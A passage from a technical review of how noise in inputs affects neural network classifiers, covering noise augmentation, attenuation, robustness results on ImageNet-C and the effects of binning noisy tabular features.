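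Noise already in the recorded data differs from noise added by augmentation because each record's error stays the same on every training pass. Over 50 passes with augmentation, a network trains on 50 versions of each patient's record and cannot memorise any one of them. With recorded noise, it trains on the same wrong value 50 times, and a flexible network may fit that value exactly.

With very many records, the two kinds of noise lead to the same best rule, because the errors average out across patients instead of across passes. With few records, recorded noise is worse. Skurichina and colleagues show this for the linear discriminant, where a limited number of noise draws leaves an extra random term in the estimated variances and usually makes the classifier worse. In their simulations, noise worked less well than the equivalent weight decay with few draws and about as well with many.

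Both kinds of noise flatten the relationship between a feature and the outcome, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the feature with the outcome, divided by the variance of the feature. Independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but raises the variance from s² to s² + σ², where s² is the variance of the clean feature. The slope therefore shrinks by the factor

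s² / (s² + σ²).

If σ is half the feature's spread, the factor is 0.8, and a true slope of 2 is estimated as 1.6. More records don't correct this, since they only make the estimate of 1.6 more precise.

In the four-case example, s² has to include the difference between the classes, so it is 0.0104 for A and 0.34 for B. Noise would shrink the slope of a line that used only A to 21% of its clean value, and the slope of a line that used only B to 89%.

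If future inputs are equally noisy, the flatter line gives the best linear prediction, because part of any unusually high reading is probably noise. It is wrong for clean inputs and for estimating the feature's true effect on the outcome.

With equally common classes and one feature, attenuation doesn't change which class a least-squares classifier predicts, because the fitted line still crosses 50% at the feature's average. Attenuation does change some predictions when one class is more common. If one patient in five is ill, the line is at 20% at the average and has to rise another 30 points before the classifier predicts illness. Multiplying the slope by 0.8 puts that threshold 1.25 times as far from the average, so the classifier flags fewer patients.

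Recorded noise also affects how much noise a developer should add. The variances of independent errors add, so training data with recorded noise σ₁ and augmentation noise σ₂ has total noise √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the records already contain noise of 0.15 and future inputs will have 0.25, the right amount to add is 0.20. If the records and future inputs are equally noisy, any augmentation creates a mismatch. If the records are noisier than the future inputs, adding noise can't help, and the developer would need to denoise the training data, which a later section covers.

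### Networks that master one kind of noise and fail on another

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that training on noise can have very specific effects. It compared people with image networks on photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose a category. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did worse than people on almost every distortion. Under strong uniform noise, in which each pixel's error is equally likely to take any value between two limits, one of the networks labelled nearly every picture a bottle.

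They then trained new networks from scratch on distorted pictures. Each beat the human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (also called impulse noise) performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look similar to people.

Training networks on more kinds of distortion didn't make them robust to noise they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on all but one of the distortions in their experiment. One network's training left out uniform noise, and the other's left out salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on the eight distortions they had seen. On the noise left out, they classified only about 11% to 14% of pictures correctly, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

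These results concern heavy noise, and neither kind was Gaussian. Rusak, Schott and colleagues got a much more favourable result with Gaussian noise in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs, and trained it further with noise added to half of the pictures in each batch. They also tuned σ, trying nine values.

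The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over its five severity levels. The column for other corruptions covers blur, weather and digital effects. For the last row, a second network learned to produce the pixel noise that caused the most classification errors, while the classifier was trained to resist that noise.

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Other corruptions |
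|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 29% | 24% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 58% | 57% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 67% | 64% | 45.2% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 65% | 64% | 47.7% |

Training with σ = 0.5 noise doubled accuracy under Gaussian noise. Training with the benchmark's own five noise levels raised it further, as one would expect when the training and test noise match. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.2 points. Training on Gaussian noise also more than doubled accuracy under impulse noise, the kind of transfer that Geirhos and colleagues had not found. However, accuracy on foggy images fell from 46% to 44% with σ = 0.5.

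Rusak and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues to the far stronger noise in the earlier study. Clipping may be another reason. At σ = 0.5, at least 32% of pixel values fall outside the brightness range and become fully dark or fully bright, so the training noise already resembles impulse noise. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so pixel values could change more before reaching the limit.

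The benefit of Gaussian augmentation also depends on the training procedure. Ford and colleagues had earlier found only a small benefit when they trained a different network from scratch, added noise to every picture, and drew σ at random between zero and a maximum. Rusak and colleagues' own network also did worse when they trained it from scratch than when they first trained it on clean photographs.

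They chose σ = 0.5 for its accuracy on ImageNet-C, the same benchmark they report, so their results are probably slightly better than a user should expect. However, they found a similar optimum on corrupted MNIST digits, where training with noise raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4% and clean accuracy from 99.1% to 99.3%.

The loss of clean accuracy is tiny compared with the 3 points lost in the four-case example, partly because half of the training data stayed clean. A standard linear discriminant fitted to an equal mix of clean and noisy patient data would misclassify 2.2% of clean inputs and 7.4% of noisy ones, instead of 3.0% and 7.0%. A photograph also contains far more information than two measurements do. Its grain shows how noisy it is, so a large network can in principle use fine detail in clean pictures and ignore it in noisy ones.

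### Does the specificity persist with more training data?

Geirhos and colleagues controlled exactly which distortions their networks were trained on. Researchers can no longer do this for models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, many of which are already blurred, compressed or noisy. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that good results on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on the test distortions. They easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a large public collection of web images. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION.

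They then designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. The distance from LAION rose to about 70. They tested 58 models, many of them trained on web-scale data. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but was much lower on the new distortions, where the models also differed far more from one another.

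This fits the idea that robustness still depends on what the training data contained, but doesn't prove it. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each new distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could do no better than guess. Some of the drop is therefore due to the pictures being hard, and would occur even in a model that generalised perfectly. The best models also matched or outperformed the best of 19 human observers on these unfamiliar distortions, whereas the networks of 2018 had beaten people only on distortions they had trained on.

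Training on noisy web pictures does not fully protect a classifier against Gaussian noise either. The large CLIP model in the previous section misclassified most of ImageNet-C's noisy photographs, though it had to choose among 1,000 classes rather than 16.

In small networks, the benefit of added noise clearly still depends on the kind of noise. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, trained networks on small greyscale pictures of clothing and added noise to an inner layer rather than to the input. They measured how a particular change to the pictures, such as motion blur, altered the activity in that layer, and gave the noise the same pattern of variances and correlations. Under fairly strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with this noise, 30% without noise and 29% with independent noise of the same total strength.

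For most everyday changes to an image, noise fitted to a different change gave little or no benefit. However, noise fitted to one adversarial attack also helped against other attacks, as did noise fitted to the effect of Gaussian noise on the input. Whether the benefit transfers therefore depends on the disturbances compared, even within the same network.

Neither study trains a large model on web-scale data with one kind of noise deliberately left out. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the progress since 2018 comes from better generalisation and how much from training sets that now include the noise.

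### Choosing the training noise when the test noise is unknown

Test noise can sometimes be measured. If an instrument reads the same patient twice in quick succession, the difference between the two readings has a variance of 2σ², so dividing the standard deviation of many such differences by √2 gives σ. Each feature needs its own measurement, and the method misses any bias that affects both readings equally.

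When σ remains uncertain, it matters how much a wrong guess lowers accuracy. The next table extends the four-case example to five noise levels and gives the percentage of inputs misclassified.

| Training σ | Test σ = 0 | Test σ = 0.05 | Test σ = 0.1 | Test σ = 0.2 | Test σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 19.6 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 22.5 |
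| 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 15.1 |

Matched training is best in every column, but once the inputs are noisy, overestimating σ adds less error than underestimating it. At a test σ of 0.2, training at 0.4 adds 0.3 points of error, while training at 0.1 adds 2.5. Someone who doesn't know which of the five levels to expect could train at 0.2, which is never more than 3.0 points worse than the best choice. If most inputs will be clean and the rest only slightly noisy, 0.05 is more attractive because it adds almost no error on clean inputs and cuts the error at a test σ of 0.1 by more than half.

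These figures depend on the two invented features, so a developer should make the same table for the real task by training a few networks at different noise levels and testing each one on held-out data at every level that might occur. Averaging each network's errors, weighted by how likely each test level is, gives its expected error. Skurichina and colleagues also tuned the noise separately for each training set.

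Training can draw σ at random from a range instead of using a single value. In the results of Rusak and colleagues, a network trained on several levels did better on Gaussian noise than one trained on a single strong level, by 67% to 58%. This suggests using a range if the noise will be Gaussian but its strength is uncertain. The network trained on the single strong level did better on blur, weather and digital effects, so that approach may be preferable if the kind of disturbance is also uncertain. In either case, leaving half of each batch clean, as they did, is a sensible default.

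For tabular data, Teague recommends adding the same noise in training as in use if the noise profile is known, and otherwise relying on general regularisation such as weight decay. Bishop's result implies that the two methods are closely related when the noise is weak. Adding noise has the advantage that σ is in the units of the data, so a developer can compare it with the accuracy of the instrument.

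The best noise for robustness may also differ from the best noise for clean accuracy. Skurichina and colleagues found that when the real data occupy only a few directions in feature space, noise directed towards an example's nearest neighbours improved accuracy on small training sets more than equal noise in all directions, because it keeps the artificial examples close to where real ones occur. A faulty sensor can produce errors that move an example away from the real data, so a network that has to cope with independent errors in every feature needs to be trained on them.

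## What binning does to a noisy value

Binning changes the values the network receives, whereas training on noisy inputs makes the network itself more tolerant of noise. Binning works well when the clean values form groups several σ apart, as the black and white pixels of a digit do. When the values are spread evenly, some always lie close to a cut-point, and binning replaces many small errors with fewer, larger ones.

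### From noisy value to bin code

The preprocessing step compares the noisy value x̃ = x + ε with the cut-points and passes a code for its bin, such as the bin's number, to the network. Noise therefore changes the network's input only if it moves the value across a cut-point, and crossing by any amount is enough.

Suppose the clean value lies a distance a above the lower cut-point of its bin, and w − a below the upper one. It leaves the bin if the noise is below −a or above w − a. These two events can't both happen, so their probabilities add up:

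P(bin change) = Φ(−a/σ) + Φ(−(w − a)/σ).

With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, the value 0.37 is 0.07 above the cut-point at 0.3 and 0.03 below the one at 0.4. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 moves it into a different bin 6.7% of the time, almost always upwards. With σ = 0.1, it changes bins 62% of the time.

How often noise moves a value into another bin depends strongly on the value's position within its bin. At σ = 0.02, a value of 0.35, in the middle of the bin, changes bins only 1.2% of the time, while a value of 0.399 does so 48% of the time. Near a cut-point, even a change smaller than a bin can therefore have an effect, although *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, suggests that such changes have none.

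### Evenly spread values

Averaging the formula over every position gives the share of all values that change bin. The table shows this share at σ = 0.1 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outermost bins have no outer cut-point, so a noisy value above 1 stays in the top bin.

| Equal bins | Bin width w | Values that change bin | Typical rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 8% | 0.144 |
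| 3 | 0.33 | 16% | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 57% | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 76% | 0.014 |

The last column shows the rounding error that binning introduces. If the network receives the centre of each bin, even a clean value has this error, which is equally likely to be anything between −w/2 and w/2. Its variance is w²/12, and its typical (root-mean-square) size is w/√12.

The rounding error has the same variance as the noise when the bin width w is √12·σ, or about 3.5σ. This roughly matches the three-bin case in the table, where noise still moves 16% of the values into a different bin. In a long row of bins, reducing that share to 5% requires bins about 16σ wide, and the rounding error then has 21 times the variance of the noise. Bins wide enough to prevent most bin changes can therefore introduce more error than the noise did.

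For evenly spread values, away from the ends of the range, the two errors simply add up. The squared difference between the binned noisy value and the clean value averages

σ² + w²/12,

because the position of the noisy value within its bin is unrelated to the noise that put it there. Binning therefore never brings such values closer to their clean values on average.

Binning also makes the disturbance more uneven. With ten bins and σ = 0.02, only 14% of the values change bin, but each of those jumps by 0.1. The root-mean-square change in the network's input is 0.038, almost twice the 0.02 it would be without binning. In a linear classifier with many such features, the noise in the score would also nearly double.

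Ibias and colleagues similarly report that binning increased the number of value changes caused by noise by about 10% on average. Taken literally, this is puzzling, because Gaussian noise changes practically every unbinned value, so binning can only lower that count. They may have measured the size of the changes instead, or included changes caused by moving the cut-points.

### Values that form groups

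Binning does much better on MNIST. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, found that about 82% of MNIST pixels are close to 0 and 8% close to 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. With a single cut-point at 0.5, midway between these extremes, noise moves a fully black or white pixel into the other bin about once in 3.5 million draws at σ = 0.1, 0.6% of the time at σ = 0.2, 4.8% at σ = 0.3 and 16% at σ = 0.5.

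Binning protects the grey pixels less well. At σ = 0.1, about one in ten changes bin, or around eight per image. Using more bins would cause many more pixels to change bin. With ten bins, the nearest cut-point is only 0.1 from black, so at σ = 0.1 about 16% of the black pixels change bin, or roughly 100 per image.

The advantage also disappears under strong noise if the image has already been clipped. At σ = 0.5, clipping alone leaves a black pixel with a root-mean-square error of 0.34. Thresholding the pixel to black or white raises the error to 0.40, because one black pixel in six becomes white and is wrong by the full range. The two errors are about equal near σ = 0.3, and below that thresholding gives the smaller error.

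Colour photographs don't have such groups. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports how many pixels an attacker could push into a different bin with a small change. In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels could be moved this way. For CIFAR-10, the paper replaced each pixel's colour with the nearest of 300 fixed colours, and its result for the median image implies that a pixel could reach between four and five of these colours on average. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, unlike the attacker's change, but the effect of both depends on how many values lie near a border between bins.

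Chen and colleagues explain the dilemma with images of a single pixel, whose brightness range consists of many narrow intervals that alternate between two classes. With far fewer bins than intervals, each bin mixes both classes and accuracy is poor. With about as many bins as intervals, the bins are so narrow that a small change in brightness moves the pixel into the next one. No choice of bins gives both good accuracy and stability on such data.

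Binning can also treat the whole input at once, by replacing it with the nearest clean example. Eykholt and colleagues prove that this removes every change of size up to ε if examples with different labels are more than 2ε apart and a linear classifier can separate the clean examples. For Gaussian noise, the guarantee is only probabilistic. If two clean examples are a distance D apart, noise brings the input closer to the wrong one with probability Φ(−D/2σ). The proof assumes that the clean version of the input is among the stored examples, which is rarely true for a new patient or photograph.

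### The limit from information theory

Binning a noisy input cannot add information about its class. Let y be the class, x̃ the noisy input and z its binned version. The data processing inequality states that

I(z; y) ≤ I(x̃; y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement for accuracy with two classes. The best possible classifier for processed inputs makes at least as many errors as the best possible one for the unprocessed inputs. This must be so because a classifier for x̃ could always do the binning itself as its first step.

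Binning noisy values can reduce accuracy considerably. Suppose a classifier combines 100 independent noisy features, and the averages of two equally common classes are 0.4 standard deviations apart on each. The best classifier for the unbinned values gets 2.3% of inputs wrong. If every feature is split at a single cut-point midway between the class averages, the lowest possible error is 5.4%, because a value just above the cut-point counts as much as one far above it. Four quantile bins lower the error to about 3.2%, and ten lower it to about 2.5%, provided the classifier can give each bin its own weight. With one feature, a cut-point at the best threshold would not reduce accuracy.

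Real networks are not the best possible classifiers for their noisy inputs, and binning can bring them closer. This is clearest when the network was trained on clean data. For example, if a linear classifier trained on clean digits in pure black and white has a margin of 0.2 on a digit, noise with σ = 0.1 flips its prediction 2.3% of the time. If the pixels are first binned with a cut-point at 0.5, the chance that even one of the 784 changes is about 0.02%. This doesn't violate the limit, because a classifier trained on noisy digits could have learned the same thresholding. Turgeman and Tirer consider it trivial that processing helps a trained classifier if it makes the test data more like the training data.

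However, binning doesn't help every classifier trained on clean data. In the previous section's example with measurements A and B, noise of σ = 0.2 caused a 29% error rate because the classifier relied on A. Splitting each measurement into two bins midway between the class averages makes A a perfect predictor on the clean training data, so the classifier relies on it entirely. Noise then puts A in the wrong bin 31% of the time, which raises the error rate slightly, to 31%.

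A shortage of training examples can also leave room for preprocessing. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes with normally distributed features of equal spread and a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class average, estimated from N examples per class. With d features, its error is approximately

Φ(−√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²))),

where √S is half the distance between the true class averages, in spreads. Their preprocessing reduces the number of features while keeping the full distance between the classes. With √S = 1.5 and 100 examples per class, going from 2,000 features to 1,000 lowers the error from 26% to 20%. With 10,000 examples per class, the gain shrinks to 7.1% against 6.9%, and the best possible error is 6.7%. Training and test data have the same noise here, so the gain doesn't come from fixing a mismatch.

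They prove that this gain exists for every finite N when both classes have equally many examples, but the proof covers a linear projection, not binning. Binning might help for a similar reason, by giving the network fewer accidental details to fit. It may also give the network more of them, because using a separate input for each of a feature's ten bins turns 30 features into 300 inputs.

Binning can also help a network that is too sensitive to small changes. If the network has memorised a narrow region around one unusual patient, noise can push other patients into it. Binning prevents any such region from being narrower than a bin, because every value within a bin gives the same output. The network should normally be trained on binned values too. If binning is added to a network trained on unbinned values, the rounding error creates a mismatch between the training data and the new inputs.

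### Where to put the cut-points

When σ is small compared with the bins, the share of values that change bin is about

0.8σ · Σⱼ p(cⱼ),

where p(cⱼ) is the density of clean values at cut-point cⱼ. The best places for cut-points, as far as noise is concerned, are therefore the gaps where few values lie. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, offers three methods that ignore the class labels, and none of them looks for gaps directly.

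Equal-width binning divides the range into intervals of the same size. In the earlier table of 10,000 incomes, ten bins are each 100,000 euros wide because of the millionaire. Nearly everyone falls into the lowest bin, so noise rarely changes a code, but the code is almost useless. Without the millionaire, the bins are 11,000 euros wide, and noise with σ = 2,000 euros moves about 14% of people into a different bin.

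Bins of equal width can also put distinct groups of values in the same bin. Chen and colleagues give the example of single-pixel images in which the pixel is close to 0.6 in one class and close to 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns every image white, so the classes become indistinguishable. A cut-point at 0.8 separates them, and noise of σ = 0.1 would push only about 2.3% of the pixels across it.

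Quantile binning puts the same number of values in each bin, so an extreme income has no effect on the other bins. For a given number of bins, the codes also keep as much information about the value as possible. But the cut-points are closest together where the data is densest. With ten quantile bins, the bins next to the median are only about 4,400 euros wide, and the same 2,000-euro error moves about 25% of people into a different bin.

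K-means binning groups nearby values into clusters and puts each cut-point halfway between neighbouring cluster centres. If the data has well-separated groups and the number of bins matches, the cut-points usually fall in the gaps. If the data forms one lump, k-means still splits it. K-means is also sensitive to outliers, so with three bins, one extreme value could occupy a bin by itself. Chen and colleagues left k-means out of their reported results because of this sensitivity.

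Label-based methods place cut-points where the mix of classes changes. Ibias and colleagues use one cut-point per feature, chosen to give the highest balanced accuracy. *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (2022) grows a small decision tree for each feature and uses its leaves as bins. ChiMerge, one of the methods in Akritidis, Stergiopoulos and Bozanis's *How Discretization Affects Software Defect Detection Tasks*, starts with many intervals and merges neighbours that have similar class proportions.

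Merging removes cut-points that don't help separate the classes. If illness is equally common at all body temperatures between 36 and 37 °C, ChiMerge merges the bins in that range, which removes the noise within it without losing any information that temperature alone gives about illness. But most of these methods consider one feature at a time. If a feature matters only in combination with another, the class mix may be the same across its bins, and the method then merges bins that the network needs to tell the classes apart.

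### How far one bin change moves the input

The network's input also depends on how the bins are coded. An integer code is the bin's number. A one-hot code has one entry per bin, with a 1 for the bin that contains the value and 0 everywhere else. A thermometer code has one entry per cut-point, with a 1 for every cut-point below the value and 0 everywhere else. The table gives the straight-line distance between codes for ten bins.

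| Code | Fourth bin | Distance to the next bin | Distance from lowest to highest bin | Next bin as a share of the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | 4 | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Thermometer | 1110000000 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| One-hot | 0001000000 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 100% |

Moderate noise nearly always moves a value into a neighbouring bin. With an integer code, this changes the input only slightly compared with the difference between high and low values. A one-hot code doesn't represent the order of the bins, so moving to a neighbouring bin changes the input as much as moving to any other bin.

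The effect on the prediction also depends on the weights. With a one-hot code, each bin has its own weight, learned only from examples in that bin. If few training examples fall in a bin, its weight is poorly estimated, and noise may push test values into that bin. With a thermometer code, each weight is the step from one bin to the next, so a penalty on large weights directly limits the jumps. An integer code has a single weight per neuron, which makes every step equal. This suits relationships that rise or fall steadily, but later layers must model the relationship if, say, both low and high values indicate illness.

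*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) proposed the thermometer code as a defence against adversarial perturbations, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that it gave limited protection against a stronger attack. Neither result concerns random noise.

*TALENT* (2024), a toolbox for tabular data, also includes the Johnson code, in which entries change from 0 to 1 one at a time, as in a thermometer code, and then back to 0 in the same order. It needs five entries for ten bins, and neighbouring bins differ in one entry. But the lowest and highest bins also differ in one entry, so the two extremes are as close in the code as neighbouring bins.

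Piecewise-linear encoding also keeps the value's position within its bin. *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) combines such a position with quantile bins and points out that, unlike plain binning, the result is continuous and keeps close values close. This removes the jumps at the cut-points, but noise too small to move a value out of its bin, which plain binning would remove, now reaches the network.

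### Cut-points learned from noisy data

So far the cut-points have been fixed, but noise in the training data can move them. Equal-width bins depend on the smallest and largest values, which noise pushes outwards. If 10,000 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding noise of σ = 0.1 typically stretches their range to about −0.28 to 1.28. Ten equal bins then become more than 50% wider, and the two outermost bins contain no clean values.

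Noise moves quantile cut-points less. If a feature is normally distributed and the noise has half its standard deviation, the standard deviation of the noisy values is 12% larger. Every other quantile then lies 12% farther from the median, which changes only through sampling error.

Ibias and colleagues measured such shifts with noise of up to 10% of the range. They computed bins from clean and noisy versions of each data set using two methods, deciles and the single label-based cut-point, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Bin sizes changed by up to 40%, but by no more than 10% with the better method for each data set. The number of bins was not directly related to the size of the shift.

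Noise in the training data can systematically shift a cut-point chosen from the labels if the classes have different spreads. Suppose healthy patients average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ill patients average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The cut-point with the highest balanced accuracy is 0.28. Adding noise of σ = 0.3 to the training data moves it to 0.47, because the noise widens the healthy group proportionally more. The new cut-point is the best one if future patients' values are equally noisy. If their values are clean, the shift raises the share of ill patients below the cut-point from 0.8% to 3.8%.

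An algorithm can find good cut-points even in noisy data if the values form well-separated groups. Chen and colleagues use one that picks the most common pixel value, discards all pixels within a set distance of it, and repeats this until it has enough values. It then replaces each pixel with the nearest of these values. The noise in their model is most often zero, so the most common values remain at or near the true levels. They prove that, with enough pixels, the algorithm finds each level to within a small error ν with high probability. After that, changing a pixel by up to 5ν does not change its bin. The proof requires the levels to be more than 16ν apart and the noise already in the data to be at most an eighth of the gap between them.

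## Experiments on binning: robustness gained and accuracy lost

Experiments are consistent with the calculations in the previous section, which suggest that binning should help on some data and hurt on others, depending on how the values are distributed and how strong the noise is. In the most direct test, Ibias and colleagues found that binning made a network's accuracy steadier under Gaussian noise on two large tables, but results on three small tables were mixed. Binning usually lowered accuracy on clean data only slightly. Studies of adversarial attacks report much larger gains in robustness, but those gains depend partly on how the attacks work, so they may not carry over to random noise.

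### A direct test with Gaussian noise

Ibias and colleagues chose six tables of numerical features, each with two classes. Three are small: Ionosphere (351 radar signals), Sonar (208 echoes from mines and rocks) and the Wisconsin breast cancer data. Accelerometer and Higgs (particle collisions) have about 100,000 rows each. The sixth, which records failures of air pressure systems, has missing values, so they used it only in a preliminary comparison without noise.

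In that comparison, they trained four kinds of model on the raw values and on 12 binned versions of each table. Four versions used equal-width bins and four used k-means (2, 4, 10 or 100 bins in each case), three used bins with equal numbers of values (2, 4 or 10 bins), and one split each feature at a single cut-point chosen using the labels. The label-based cut-point gave the best accuracy on average, but deciles (ten bins with equal numbers of values) did better on some tables. They kept these two methods for the noise tests.

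The noise tests used a network with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 neurons. Ibias and colleagues left it untuned because they thought a very good network might do well on any version of the data, hiding the differences between versions. They trained one copy on raw values rescaled to between 0 and 1, one on deciles and one on the two-bin version. All three had the same starting weights and the same split into training and test data.

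The noise affected every value in the chosen part of the data, with a strength of up to 10% of the feature's range. As explained earlier, this wording leaves σ uncertain by a factor of about three. They ran the whole experiment ten times and averaged the results for four placements of the noise:

- Neither part of the data is noisy, as with carefully checked laboratory measurements.
- Only the training data is noisy. This can happen when a developer trains on readings from an old sensor and a more precise one later replaces it.
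- Only the test data is noisy, because the developer trained on curated data and real inputs turn out to be rougher.
- Both are noisy, because the same imprecise sensor supplies all the data.

### Which version changed least

The table shows which version's accuracy changed least when Ibias and colleagues added noise. A dash means they name no winner in their text. They also mention one tie with raw data when only the training data was noisy. By elimination, this tie must be on the breast cancer data.

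| Data set | Noise in training data only | Noise in test data only | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | Deciles | Deciles | Raw |
| Sonar | Deciles | Raw | Raw |
| Breast cancer | Tie | Raw | – |
| Accelerometer | Two bins | Two bins | Two bins |
| Higgs | Two bins | Two bins | Two bins |

They conclude that binned data is more robust than raw data wherever the noise is. The table supports a weaker claim. Binned data wins nine of the 13 cells with a clear winner, but there are two binned versions and only one raw version. If all three were equally robust, a binned version would still win two thirds of the cells by chance, or between eight and nine.

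The large tables provide better evidence. The two-bin version did better in all six of their cells. This would rarely happen by chance, although the three cells in each row are not fully independent because they share the same clean result. On the small tables, binned data did better in three cells and raw data in four.

Small tables also give less precise accuracy estimates. If the test set was a quarter of the Sonar data, it had 52 echoes, and one more error would lower accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points. A quarter of the Higgs data is 25,000 rows, enough to measure accuracy to within a fraction of a point.

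The strength of the noise may explain why two bins did better than deciles on the large tables. If σ is 10% of the range and the Higgs features are normally distributed, σ is about 0.88 of each feature's standard deviation. Noise then moves about 23% of values across the median, which separates the two bins, but about 75% into a different decile.

### Steadier accuracy can still be lower accuracy

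The change in accuracy differs from accuracy under noise. The next table shows invented results for two networks, where steadiness is measured by the standard deviation across the four placements. Ibias and colleagues use the same measure in their overall comparison.

| Network | No noise | Training only | Test only | Both | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 90% | 86% | 80% | 85% | 3.6 points |
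| Binned inputs | 75% | 74% | 72% | 73% | 1.1 points |

The binned network is more than three times as steady as the raw network but at least 8 points less accurate in every column. A network can be perfectly steady and still useless if it gives every input the same class.

A network with low clean accuracy also has less accuracy to lose. *Improving neural network's robustness on tabular data with D-Layers* (Xia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary network classified 68% of a similar Higgs data set correctly without noise. Noise can therefore lower its accuracy by only about 18 points before it reaches the 50% expected from guessing. If binning lowered the clean accuracy to 62%, the largest possible fall would be 12 points.

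The standard deviation also counts improvements as instability. Adding noise to the training data can raise a network's accuracy on noisy test data, which would make the network look less robust.

On Sonar, deciles had the lowest standard deviation in accuracy across the four placements, although accuracy on raw data changed least in two of the three noisy ones. The raw network's standard deviation was probably higher because its accuracy changed a lot when only the training data was noisy.

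If binning barely lowers accuracy on clean data, as Ibias and colleagues report, then a smaller drop under noise means higher accuracy under noise. But the loss on clean data has to be small for each dataset and each kind of binning. On Higgs, deciles gave the best clean accuracy in the preliminary comparison, while the two-bin version changed least under noise. The two-bin version therefore started from a lower accuracy, and its smaller change may or may not have made up the difference.

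The experiment also lacks a network trained on raw values with noise augmentation, so it can't show whether binning is better than the simplest alternative.

### The cost on clean tables

Without noise, binned data sometimes did better than raw data, which surprised Ibias and colleagues. On Sonar, the quantile bins and the label-based cut-point beat raw data with all four kinds of model, and the best version split each feature once, at the median. With 12 binned versions, the best one can easily beat raw data by chance on such a small dataset. An advantage across all four models is less likely to be due to chance, though they may all have benefited from the same lucky choice of test rows.

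The networks trained on binned data also fitted their training data more closely than the network trained on raw data, but had a higher loss on the test data. This overfitting is surprising, because binning removes detail. The scale of the inputs may explain it. Ibias and colleagues describe rescaling only for the raw data. If they entered deciles as the numbers 0 to 9, each feature had a standard deviation of about 2.9, compared with perhaps 0.18 for a raw feature scaled to [0, 1]. Larger inputs make a network learn faster and can make it overfit sooner. Rescaling every version of the data to the same standard deviation would separate the effect of binning from that of scale.

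Research on decision trees had found only a small loss of accuracy decades earlier. In *On Changing Continuous Attributes into Ordered Discrete Attributes*, Catlett binned features to speed up training, not to remove noise. His program placed the first cut-point where it gave the most information about the class, then looked for more within the resulting intervals, up to about seven per feature. He divided each data set at random at least 20 times and compared trees grown from raw and binned values. Binning seldom reduced accuracy significantly and sometimes improved it. Training was typically more than ten times faster on data with many continuous features.

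One of his data sets consists of artificial waveforms with added noise, so both the training and the test data are noisy. Half of its 42 features are unrelated to the class. Even with a single cut-point per feature, trees were about as accurate as those grown from raw values, and training on the binned values was about 14 times faster.

This result is weaker evidence about neural networks, because a decision tree only compares values with thresholds. Binning removes little that a tree would have used if the cut-points are well placed. Catlett notes that with a single continuous feature and enough cut-points, the tree would be the same with or without binning. A network can also use the exact distance from a threshold, which binning removes.

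In *Binning as a Pretext Task*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024) expect binning the inputs to do more harm with tables than with images. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels can make up for detail lost in one pixel, but when a model predicts diabetes from a table, other columns can't replace the detail lost by rounding a patient's blood sugar. Their argument assumes that a table's features are independent, which is often untrue. In the breast cancer data, for example, several features describe the size of a cell nucleus, so one can partly restore the detail lost in another.

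Lee and colleagues' experiments test this only indirectly. On 13 data sets, they compared two ways of pretraining a network before training it with labels. One binned the inputs at random during pretraining, and the other left the inputs unchanged and trained the network to predict their bin numbers. Predicting bin numbers gave better results on all 13 data sets, with an advantage of 0.1 to 3 percentage points on the ten classification tasks. But on eight of those ten, the networks pretrained on binned inputs did at least as well as a simple network without pretraining. Pretraining may have made up for some loss from binning, but the loss can't have been very large.

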